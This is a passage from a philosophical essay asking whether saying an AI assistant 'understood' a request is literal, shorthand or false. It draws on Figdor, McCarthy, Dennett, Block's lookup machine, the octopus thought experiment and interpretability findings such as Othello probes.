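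Figdor also appeals to mathematical models in *2. The Evidence*, a post about her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*. The drift-diffusion model describes someone choosing between two options as accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold. It captures the fact that people make more mistakes when they have to choose quickly. Scientists developed it for humans and then found that it also fitted fruit flies. *Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers trained flies to choose the stronger of two smells and then varied their strengths. When the smells were closer in strength, the flies accumulated evidence more slowly and made more mistakes, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in the *FoxP* gene took longer to reach similar accuracy.

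Figdor takes this as strong evidence, though not proof, that flies make decisions in the same sense that people do. She thinks our psychological concepts are changing the way our concepts of physical substances did after chemists introduced the periodic table. In her view, we used to judge whether something was a real decision by its resemblance to human beings, and we are starting to use scientific models instead.

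The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker hold that it is nonsense to say that a brain decides, because the rules for such words restrict them to whole persons. Figdor answers that the rules can change with the evidence, and that a whole and its parts can do the same thing, just as a planet and the atomic nuclei in it both rotate. *Does the Brain Think?* (2022) offers a more charitable interpretation, on which "the brain thinks" is a figure of speech and "brain" refers to the whole human being. Similarly, someone who says that "the network" understood a request may mean the whole product.

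Figdor finds the metaphorical reading even weaker. In a reply to Schwitzgebel's post, she asks who ever "naturally" thought Hubel and Wiesel were describing their data metaphorically. She suspects people call the description a metaphor only because they have already decided that neurons can't literally prefer anything.

The remaining rival, which Figdor thinks is the strongest, is close to the shorthand reading. It holds that scientists use "decide" literally of flies, but in a separate technical sense that refers either to mere behaviour or to a weakened version of what people do. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor objects that nobody has given a good reason to draw this line between human beings and everything else. If "decide" refers only to behaviour in flies, why not in people too? Calling the fly's capacity a weakened version also assumes that ours is the standard. She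 compares this to saying that a mantis shrimp's vision is inferior to ours when it is only different.

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most of these uses extend senses the words already had, and that those senses may be behaviourist. "Prefer", for example, can mean little more than "regularly choose", even when said of a person. If "understand" has such a sense too, it may be the one we use when we say that a dog understands "sit", and people could apply it to an assistant without giving the word a new meaning. Figdor's objection to drawing a line around human beings would have little force here, since this modest sense would apply to them as well. But someone who said "The assistant understood me" in this sense would leave open whether it understands in any richer sense.

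### Who is begging the question?

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, accuses Figdor of begging the question, a charge she often makes against her opponents. He thinks the drift-diffusion model can explain how flies decide if we already accept that they do, but can't show that they decide. He imagines a man who, without knowing it, is the last human in a world of mindless automata that look and behave like people. The man reasons that the others probably have minds, because this is the simplest explanation of their behaviour, but he is wrong.

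Figdor answered that scientists do nothing wrong when they assume that flies are making decisions, since this is how they normally extend a model to new cases. García Rodríguez (2020) agrees in *Reply to Figdor*, but points out that Figdor, unlike the scientists, is trying to find out whether "decide" literally applies to flies, so she can't assume that it does.

Drayson has a similar worry. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of traffic, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. She adds that other models of human decision-making, which describe steps of reasoning or activity in particular brain areas, haven't been successfully applied to flies, and she counts this as evidence that flies don't decide. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of Figdor's book, suggests that "decide" may already have lost its everyday meaning when scientists apply the mathematical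 models to people, because the models are so abstract.

These objections considerably weaken the argument from models. They weaken the argument from verbs less, because it doesn't depend on whether any equation fits a fly's behavior.

Figdor's examples are all from biology, but *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* allows that this restriction "may well be temporary" given advances in AI. Even so, "understand" would need its own evidence. Schwitzgebel suggests that some psychological verbs apply very widely, while others, such as "confess" and "meditate", may apply only to humans and perhaps a few other species. Researchers also have no accepted equation for understanding that they could fit first to human secretaries and then to AI assistants.

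García Rodríguez proposes an alternative that may suit "understand" better. He thinks psychological categories have no core that every member shares. Members have some features from an open-ended list, and typical members have more of them. A cucumber is an atypical fruit because it isn't sweet or served for dessert, but it is still fully a fruit. An assistant could likewise be an atypical example of something that understands. The proposal needs a limit, though, since even a thermostat probably has one or two of the features.

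### Literal but false

Someone can accept that "It understood me" is literal and still think it is false. Figdor says that even if the reports about plants and neurons were all bad science, literalism could still be right, because it is only the view that such reports are the kind of statement that can be true or false.

Keeling and Street likewise point out that if models have no credences, every statement that attributes one to them is mistaken, which would be an *error theory* of these statements. They don't endorse it, because they find it plausible that models have credences, but they think the evidence is inconclusive. For example, researchers can train a second network to predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether the statement the model is processing is true. This suggests that the model carries information about truth, but Keeling and Street note that the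 same result could occur if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

Even if models have credences, researchers may be measuring them badly. Users can adjust a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. A hundred answers about *Fight Club* will vary more at a high temperature than at a low one, although the weights are the same. So a statement about a model's confidence can be literal and refer to something that exists, but still give the wrong number.

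An error theory of "It understood me" is the view that users mean something by "understood" that no current model satisfies. Searle's view of Schank's admirers fits this pattern, since he took them to be speaking literally and thought they were wrong. Such a theory is harder to defend for ordinary users, because they may mean only that the assistant had a reliable grasp of what they wanted. An error theorist would then have to show that it lacked this grasp, and pointing out that it lacks conscious experience wouldn't be enough.

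The error theorist also has to reject some complaints. If the assistant writes to the wrong Dana, the user may say "It misunderstood me", but presumably only something that can understand can misunderstand. For the error theorist, "It didn't understand me" would be true, but only because the assistant can't understand anything, and the user meant that something went wrong this time. An error theorist could recommend that people use both sentences as shorthand from now on, whatever they meant by them before.

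### Researchers who say they don't mean it

Some researchers use mental words but explicitly decline to take them literally. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the outputs of highly capable models are coherent enough for us to predict them well by attributing beliefs to the models, which was not always true of early models. The claim is only about prediction, and the paper grants that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. Grzankowski and colleagues write about "cognitive biases" in models, but explain that they use the term for convenience and would happily speak of "unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal task-performance" instead.

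These cases count against any claim that researchers always speak literally. Keeling and Street don't make that claim, and leave open that some attributions of confidence are non-literal. The disclaimers don't all favour shorthand either. Grzankowski and colleagues use "cognitive bias" as shorthand, since they give a short replacement for it that contains no mental word. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* leaves the philosophical question open, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts an interpretationist definition of belief from Daniel Dennett. On this definition, "The model believes it" is literally true whenever attributing the belief predicts the model's behaviour well enough.

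*Large Language Models* (2023), which is about understanding, defends mental descriptions of language models on practical grounds. These descriptions can help us interact with a language model and explain its behaviour to others, whereas physical models are more useful for landing a rover on Mars. But a description can be useful whether it is literal, shorthand or make-believe.

Researchers who add a disclaimer presumably expect that some readers would otherwise take them literally. This partly supports Keeling and Street's presumption, at least as a claim about readers. We can infer less about researchers who add no disclaimer, since they may think the nonliteral meaning is too obvious to mention, as the neuroscientists perhaps do with "prefer". It is a separate question whether a disclaimer frees its author from the literal claim. If a researcher says "The model understood the question",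 we could find out what she meant by challenging the word "understood" and seeing whether she replaces it with a graph or defends it.

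## Could a model literally understand on modest terms?

A researcher who defends the word "understood" may think that understanding a request takes so little that the assistant in our example plainly did it. She need not think that the model is conscious or has a mind like hers. People can truthfully say that Paris is bigger than Lyon without settling what a city is, and perhaps they can also say that an assistant understood a request without settling what a mind is.

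### McCarthy's conditions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed that it is *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is *useful* if it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. McCarthy considered it legitimate but not very useful to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, and admitted that he defended doing so partly as a provocation.

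His more practical example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. Suppose the system won't run a user's program. It may believe that the user doesn't want to run the program, or that he has used up his quota. A repairer can often test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

Someone with a complete listing of a program could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gives several reasons to mention them anyway. We usually can't observe the program's exact state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs to it may also let us draw general conclusions about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations would give us.

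McCarthy doesn't want people to ascribe beliefs to a machine freely, so he lists criteria for judging a set of beliefs as a whole. The set should contain the obvious consequences of its members, change in reasonable ways as the machine takes in information, and be as consistent as possible. It should also explain the machine's behavior as an attempt to reach its goals. If two sets do all this equally well, we should prefer the smaller one, which is why we ascribe no beliefs to stones. He compares the task to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two that work unless the message is very short.

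McCarthy was more cautious about understanding than about belief. He called understanding a difficult concept and suggested only that it should involve knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can work out the answers to questions. He thought a thermostat could believe that the room is too cold without understanding "too cold", because the separate parts of that sentence exist in our language but not in the thermostat. The assistant meets this condition better than the thermostat does, since it can handle "Dana" and "after lunch" in many other combinations.

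His test of legitimacy also applies to "understood", but how modest it is depends on what the word means when applied to people. If "The secretary understood" means only that the secretary worked out what the user wanted from what she said, then "The assistant understood" can mean the same. The test becomes demanding if the word also means that the secretary consciously grasped the request.

### The intentional stance

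The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of prediction the basis of a theory of mind. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance, because its program is too complicated for them to follow. Dennett held that anything we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs, and that human beings have beliefs in the same sense.

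Dennett thought that the patterns we pick out when we attribute beliefs are real, and not just a matter of how the observer sees things. He imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, and from her side of the conversation it is clear that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy some wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and can't see how the human managed without one. Dennett concluded that the Martian is missing a real pattern, because the human's prediction would still come true if the husband took a different road or bought a different wine, even though the physical details would change.

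McCarthy makes a related point with imaginary robots in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Even if these robots knew all the physics of their world and exactly how it began, they couldn't predict each other by simulation, because a simulation inside that world always runs more slowly than the world itself. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

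### What does "it understood" predict?

The user who says "It understood me" is in much the same position as the human listener. The weights, the text of the request and the random choices of tokens determine everything the assistant writes. But to predict a reply from them, we would have to run the whole network, and the result would hold only for that exact wording. "It predicts the next token" is a much shorter description, but it is true of every reply, so we can't use it to predict whether the assistant will write about Dana or about penguins.

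If we know that the assistant understood the request, we can predict much of what it will do next without a computer. If Dana writes back "Could we make it 2:30?", the assistant will move the same meeting again. If the user asks "What did you tell her?", the answer will include the reason. If the user writes "Actually, cancel it", the assistant will cancel the meeting and not the lunch. We would predict the same of Claude, of Gemini and of a human secretary, although they have little in common inside. These predictions can turn out to be wrong, so the claim that the assistant understood can be tested.

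Sometimes we can predict what a program will do better from a description of how it works than from the claim that it "understood". A simple program might search each message for the word "move", a name from the address book and a time. We can predict from this description that the program will fail on "Can Dana and I talk once I've eaten?" Nobody has a comparably useful description of a modern assistant. A sceptic might say that we just lack a good manual, and that we will stop talking about what the assistant understood once researchers write one.

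### Interpretationism and invented names

For interpretationists, a system really has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by how accurate it is, how wide a range of circumstances it makes predictions in, and how easy those predictions are to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" gives us reason to expect that she won't want more after several cups. People can be wrong about which explanation is good. After an hour with ELIZA, someone might explain its replies by its beliefs, but treating it as a table of stock responses is better because that also explains its mistakes.

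If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for facts about Lu, it may reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the training data and the weights explain this answer, but think a far easier explanation is that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has general beliefs about such people. They don't expect research on the inner workings of models to change this, just as we still explain people's behaviour by their beliefs despite advances in neuroscience. This prediction is their reply to sceptics who expect such research to replace talk of belief, but an interpretationist would have to reconsider if someone found a short description that explained the model's behaviour better.

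They also argue from names that models invent. The view they call *bibliotechnism* holds that a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does, and has no beliefs or intentions. They show that this view can explain a lot of new text. If a program swaps one name for another and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from sentences people wrote.

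Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote against the French monarchy, became involved in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and died in the reaction against it. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have got that reference from any earlier text.

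The name might get its reference from a person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate a model's answers, but they expect that a model without such ratings could do the task too. The person who wrote the prompt doesn't seem essential either, since a random text generator could have produced the same prompt by chance. A reader's interpretation doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose that a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before it rains. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word. If the model has intentions, however, there is no puzzle, because it could introduce a name as people do, by intending to refer to something with it.

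Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. It isn't very strong evidence, because one can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody, and they have some sympathy with that response.

The argument is about what a speaker intends, so applying it to understanding takes a different example. Suppose the user asks for a code name for the meeting with Dana, so that colleagues won't guess who it is with. The assistant suggests "Heron", and later writes "Heron is now at 2:30" in a shared channel, without mentioning Dana. Even someone who doubts that the assistant intended anything will find it hard to explain this behavior briefly without saying that the assistant understood what the name was for.

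Interpretationists can probably explain understanding in terms of belief. On this account, the assistant understood the request if the user's words led it to a correct belief about what she wanted. The belief must be correct because "understand" is a success word. It must also come from her words, since an assistant that ignored her message and found "move Dana" in her private notes would know what she wanted without understanding the message.

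### What happens inside

Goldstein and Levinstein examine what happens inside a language model as well as how it behaves. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. Internal states that represent the world should carry information about it, affect what the system does, support familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection such as evolution. They argue that language models meet all five, counting training as a form of selection.

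One of their main examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers trained a smaller network, called a *probe*, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the model uses a map of the board, because the probe itself might have computed the position from traces of the earlier moves. So the researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent a particular square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Another example is GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After it was given examples that matched words for reddish colours to numerical colour values, it could also match the words for blues.

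Other findings are less favourable. Some researchers think that the Othello model chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Language models can also learn that A is B without being able to say that B is A.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about models' dispositions to act inconclusive. Coding agents break a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, test the result and try again when something fails, which is natural to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But the goals come from the user's prompt, and an agent without stored memories keeps nothing from one session to the next. A small change in wording can also make a model behave very differently, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that every conversation creates a new agent, so the one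 that plays chess has no interest in poetry. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour.

Much of this uncertainty is about desires and lasting beliefs, so it matters less for understanding. A temp who works for a different boss every day, and forgets each one overnight, can still understand what today's boss asks him to do. Sensitivity to wording is more worrying. If the assistant moves the meeting when the user writes "after lunch" but does nothing when she writes "once I've eaten", we have reason to doubt that it understood either message.

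### From one observation to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, claim much more than this and are unusual in starting from the word "understands" itself. They begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request to help plan a weekend in Paris and makes suggestions. They then connect understanding to other mental states. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they deliberately take no position on whether it is conscious.

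Sceptics will object that the observation assumes what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and would put our success rate well above 99%. We don't think that refrigerators have beliefs or that our friends lack them. They think ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to the program wrote "this is ridiculous" after four sentences.

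But people built this record in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. A cashier who has handled a million genuine banknotes and a few crude fakes also has an excellent record, but that doesn't show she would spot a good forgery. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we are good at recognising people rather than minds in general. They answer that we also attribute mental states to fictional creatures whose bodies are nothing like ours. This doesn't help much, because a story's author decides whether its creatures have minds, so readers who take the author's word can't be mistaken.

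Because mental states are connected, it is also hard to say that ChatGPT understands without attributing other mental states to it. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who accepts that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows what the capital is. Adam would have inferred that a person who gave the same answer knew the capital, so he needs a reason to treat Claude differently. He also has to explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right.

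They seem right about knowledge, since it is hard to see how an assistant could understand a request without knowing what the user asked for. The steps to intentions and goals are easier to resist, because they start from the claim that ChatGPT *answers* questions, and one can understand a question without answering it. As they acknowledge, someone who is certain that ChatGPT has no intentions can also reverse the argument and conclude that it doesn't really answer or understand questions.

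### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues take a position between Cappelen and Dever's view and flat denial. They use *inflationism* for the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate. Their own *modest inflationism* starts from the fact that people make such attributions all the time. They treat this as evidence about what our mental concepts cover, though scientific or theoretical findings can override it.

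Grzankowski and colleagues compare the concept of belief with the concept of a plant. Biologists may persuade us that kelp isn't a plant. But when we look for the natural group that best fits the word "plant", we choose all green plants, not a narrower group that would exclude many things people have always called plants. Similarly, if a theory of belief implies that everyone who attributes beliefs to language models is wrong, its supporters should explain why so many people make this mistake. Sometimes there is a good explanation, as when someone falls for ELIZA. But Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the usual objections, which appeal to models' failures or to how developers train them, don't discredit all such attributions.

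In their view, everyday practice deserves more weight for some mental states than for others. Belief and desire can be *metaphysically undemanding*, which they illustrate with an account from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this account, to believe that the meeting is at one o'clock is to have an internal state that has that content, and can therefore be true or false, and that has the effects we ordinarily expect of such a belief. For example, it should make someone who wants to move the meeting look for it at one o'clock. They also count knowledge as undemanding. Consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency are more demanding because they tend to require a mind whose parts are closely integrated, and everyday practice counts for less there.

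Fodor's account of belief may be wrong, and Grzankowski and colleagues call it plausible rather than right. They claim that if a model meets its conditions, we may say that the model has beliefs, provided we make clear that we are using the word in this undemanding way. But that seems to make their view trivial. If "has beliefs" just means "meets Fodor's conditions", then a model that meets them has beliefs by definition. We could just as easily define "has beliefs" as "runs on electricity" and conclude that a toaster has beliefs.

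They reply that Fodor's conditions are not an arbitrary list. Human belief may involve more than these conditions, such as self-awareness or emotion, but the conditions may still pick out a simpler state that is a genuine mental kind. They call this state "F-belief" and propose, as a working hypothesis, that language models sometimes have it.

This reply needs a way to tell a genuine kind from a convenient label. One common test is whether the members of a kind share more than the features we used to define it. Researchers could look for further similarities between F-beliefs in people and in models, such as how they change with new evidence or what mistakes they produce. If there were many, "F-belief" would be a useful scientific term, and the charge of triviality would fail.

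It would be harder to show that the kind is mental. Strawson could accept all these similarities and still say that a state without experience isn't mental. Grzankowski and colleagues give no argument that would change his mind. For people who don't hold a view like his, F-belief serves many of the purposes for which we need the word "belief", and that seems a good enough reason to use the word.

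### On which side does understanding fall?

Grzankowski and colleagues mention "semantic understanding" alongside consciousness as an example of a mental capacity, but they don't say whether understanding is demanding or suggest that it is as demanding as consciousness.

We can try to use their method to describe an undemanding kind of understanding. To understand the request about Dana in this sense, the assistant would need an internal state that correctly represents what the user wants. The state would have to depend on her words in the right way, so that it would have been different if she had said "before lunch" instead. It would also need to be available for whatever the assistant does next, whether that is moving the meeting, asking which Dana she means or refusing to help. This is roughly knowledge of what someone wants, gained from what they said, so if knowledge is undemanding,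 understanding a request should be too.

This seems to be an ordinary sense of the word, close to what we check when we ask whether a human secretary understood, and to the modest sense in which a dog understands "sit".

If the assistant can't represent Dana at all without experience or some contact with the world, it can't have beliefs about Dana either. Anyone who treats belief as undemanding therefore needs a different reason to treat understanding a request as demanding.

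Other kinds of understanding may be more demanding. Understanding why the boiler failed requires grasping an explanation and perhaps some of McCarthy's general laws, though it needn't involve any experience. Understanding a friend's grief probably requires having had feelings. "The model understands", on its own, could refer to any of these, so a speaker who has good evidence that a model understands requests can easily end up claiming much more.

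### Is this too cheap?

If understanding requires so little, things that nobody wants to credit with it may qualify. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes Searle's account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that it was too hot, too cold, and just right. Searle called this his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims about computers.

One reply is that a system can meet such conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions for representation to some degree, but argue that language models meet them to a much higher degree. "Understands" could still have a threshold, as "tall" does. A footstool has some height, but it isn't tall like a skyscraper. People who use "understands" this way can say that a Roomba falls below the threshold, though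 they should admit that the threshold is vague.

Another reply is that talk of beliefs explains very little about simple machines. Some robot vacuum cleaners won't cross a black rug. We can predict this well enough by saying "It thinks the rug is a drop", but it is just as easy to say that the machine shines a light at the floor and stops when too little comes back. The second explanation also lets us predict trouble with dark tiles. By Lederman and Mahowald's standards, then, we don't need to attribute beliefs to the vacuum cleaner, but we have no comparably simple alternative for a language model.

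This reply seems to make understanding depend on what we happen to know, so that the assistant would stop understanding requests if a Martian could easily calculate all its replies. Dennett would say that it still understands, because the pattern is there whether or not the Martian needs it. But even a thermostat shows a small pattern of this kind, so the vague threshold is still necessary.

The most difficult case is a machine Ned Block imagined that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour on any subject. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to everything a person could type first, another to everything the person could type next, and so on until the hour is over. The machine only looks up the conversation so far in a table of these replies and prints the one stored beside it. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster.

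Suppose we connect Block's machine to the user's calendar and extend its table to cover calendar changes. It would then handle the request about Dana perfectly. "It looks up its replies in a table" would be true, but someone who hadn't seen the table couldn't use it to predict anything, whereas they could predict the machine's behaviour very well from "It understood the request". An interpretationist who considers only behaviour seems forced to say that the machine understands, or to adopt Chalmers's more cautious claim that it *quasi*-understands.

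Nobody could build such a machine. If a person could type any of a million sensible things at each turn, there would be 10<sup>120</sup> possible conversations after twenty turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. So when a real system converses well, we can be sure it isn't using Block's method.

Cappelen and Dever likewise reply that they treat good conversation as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists of. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, you have good evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. They think a sceptic who appeals to Block's imaginary machine must also identify something the machine lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that language models lack it too.

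Block's machine may fall short of understanding because it lacks a certain kind of internal structure. Its table stores each reply about Dana separately. If a programmer changed one reply to give the wrong surname, the replies in other conversations would stay the same, because the machine has no single record of who Dana is. In the Othello model, by contrast, researchers could change which moves the model predicted by changing its internal state for one square. We could therefore require that a single internal state underlie the different things a system does with a request. This condition excludes Block's table without mentioning consciousness. It also excludes the thermostat, which has no way to combine "too cold" with anything else.

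Strict interpretationists may not like this condition. Lederman and Mahowald count it in their view's favor that aliens with completely different insides could have beliefs. But such aliens could still meet the condition, since it doesn't matter what the shared state is made of or how it works.

The condition makes it easier for the modest claim to be false. "It understood me" could now be false even if the assistant did everything the user wanted, because a patchwork of special cases might have produced the right behaviour. Some researchers describe the Othello model as a system with thousands of narrow rules, and it isn't clear how to classify such a system. There may be no sharp line between a patchwork and an understanding with gaps.

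## What would a demanding reading require, and do today's models meet it?

Someone who thinks the modest conditions are too easy to meet has to say what else understanding requires. Chen and colleagues sort the candidates into four groups. The first requires something inside the system, such as an accurate internal model of how things fall. The second requires certain abilities. The third requires that the model or ability came about in the right way, and the fourth requires that the system has certain experiences. Chen and colleagues treat the last two as additions to the first two, not as complete accounts of understanding.

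### Two ways to predict a fall

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and returns the distance listed for that time. EQUATION calculates the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the measurements in the table, so LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right on one test and EQUATION only 76%.

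Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on the facts about both programs, including every score, but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, because he counts doing well on the test as at least part of understanding them. Dr Decode treats the scores only as clues. She chooses EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP's table doesn't.

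Someone who cares only about abilities could side with either program. LOOK-UP does better on the times in its table, but it has no answer for 2.37 seconds if the table lacks that entry. Someone who cares about history may credit LOOK-UP with some understanding because its numbers came from real objects, though perhaps it understands only those objects in those conditions, and not gravity. They would also want to know where EQUATION's formula came from, which the story leaves out. Requiring experience doesn't help to choose between the programs, since presumably neither has any.

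The same difficulty arises with real tests. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score well usually have the relevant knowledge and some practice in using it. GPT-4, now an old model, scored in the top 10%. To conclude from its score that it understood the law, we would need a reason to think that high scores go with the same knowledge and practice in models as in graduates.

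### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on words can't learn what they mean. Lyre (2024) retells their 2020 thought experiment in *Understanding AI*. Two people stranded on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing about life on land listens in through the cable. In time it can predict very accurately what each person will say, and could perhaps pass for one of them. Bender and Koller claim that it will still never grasp what the islanders' words mean.

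The octopus resembles the man in the Chinese Room, except that it found the patterns itself, as a language model does, rather than being given rules. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that how we judge such a case depends on what we think connects words to things.

Saul Kripke held that a chain of earlier uses connects words to things, so a person can refer to Napoleon while knowing almost nothing about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that such a chain could also connect a model's words to the world, through the people who wrote its training text. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to continue the existing usage. Koch argued in 2025 that a model's design can substitute for this intention, since developers build the model to continue that usage. Pepp argued in the same year that no such intention is necessary.

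These replies may show that the octopus's words have meaning without showing that the octopus understands anything. If I can refer to Napoleon without knowing who he was, my referring to him is poor evidence that I understand a question about him. Emma Borg also thinks that a model's words inherit their meaning from ours, but she denies that the model has what conscious understanding requires.

Other critics of the octopus argument think that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill cite "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which we understand although neither has a clear referent. Lyre's example is the word "bishop" in chess, whose meaning is just the role that the rules give the piece. An octopus could learn such roles from the cable. But "Dana" is different, because a request about her concerns one particular woman, and another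 woman might also fit everything the octopus has heard.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar case. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. It has never talked to a second Alex, who is so similar to the first that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. If we want to say that the system understands the first Alex but not the second, the difference can only lie in its history.

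Lyre thinks grounding comes in degrees and in three kinds. The bishop has *functional* grounding, a speaker who takes part in a community's use of language has *social* grounding, and contact with things provides *causal* grounding. He thought the models of early 2024 had a decent amount of functional grounding, a little social grounding, and causal grounding only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. He concluded that they understood language in an elementary sense.

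To show that causal grounding is gradual, Lyre imagines Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with a radio, a telephone, and books and newspapers without pictures. Lyre considers his situation essentially the same as a language model's. If we give Papageno pictures and films, then let him see the world directly, and finally let him walk around in it, it is hard to say at which step he starts to understand the news. But even at the beginning Papageno has a body that gets hungry and bumps into walls, which may be why it seems natural to say that he understands much of what he reads.

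In any case, today's assistants have more contact with the world than the octopus. Developers train many of them on images, and the assistant in our example can look up Dana's meeting and move it. Chen and colleagues count the use of such tools as direct contact with the world. The calendar entry records a real arrangement, and if the assistant changes it, Dana will turn up at a different time. That is a reply to a sceptic who says the entry is only more text.

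Contact with the world may also be the wrong requirement. Flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, but so do some bees. To call the response to bees a mistake, we need a reason to think the state's job is to detect flies, and natural selection could supply one. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states a job of this kind. They point especially to the later stages, when people's ratings favour factually accurate answers. On their view, a system doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having them wouldn't be enough.

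Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that these later stages of training matter so much. He thinks they control what a model writes without greatly changing how it represents language, and says that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without them. He and Mollo and Millière could both be right, because a state can acquire a function without changing much. Mollo and Millière are concerned with why training kept the state, which we can't determine from the model's answers.

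### Does it need to mean anything?

In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text isn't "grounded in communicative intent" or in any model of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But to understand the user's request, the assistant seems to need only to recognise her communicative intentions, not to have its own.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could well learn to represent what people want. Doing so would help it predict what they write, especially when developers train it to give answers that people prefer. They add that the sceptic has to prove a negative, which is difficult. But showing that a model could plausibly have learned this doesn't prove that it did, so we need to look at what researchers have found inside models.

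### A network that learned to add on a clock

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the old idea that understanding something means seeing how it is connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding connects the different forms one thing can take. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects things with the facts about them and can track changes in those facts, as the Othello model does with its board. *Principled* understanding connects many facts through a rule that covers them all.

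Their main example of the first tier comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in photographs or in any of several languages, and that reached full strength only for that bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern both responds to input about the bridge and affects what the model writes.

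For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz use a much smaller network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers "modulo 113". This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, except that the count wraps around at 113 instead of 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 gives the answer, 13.

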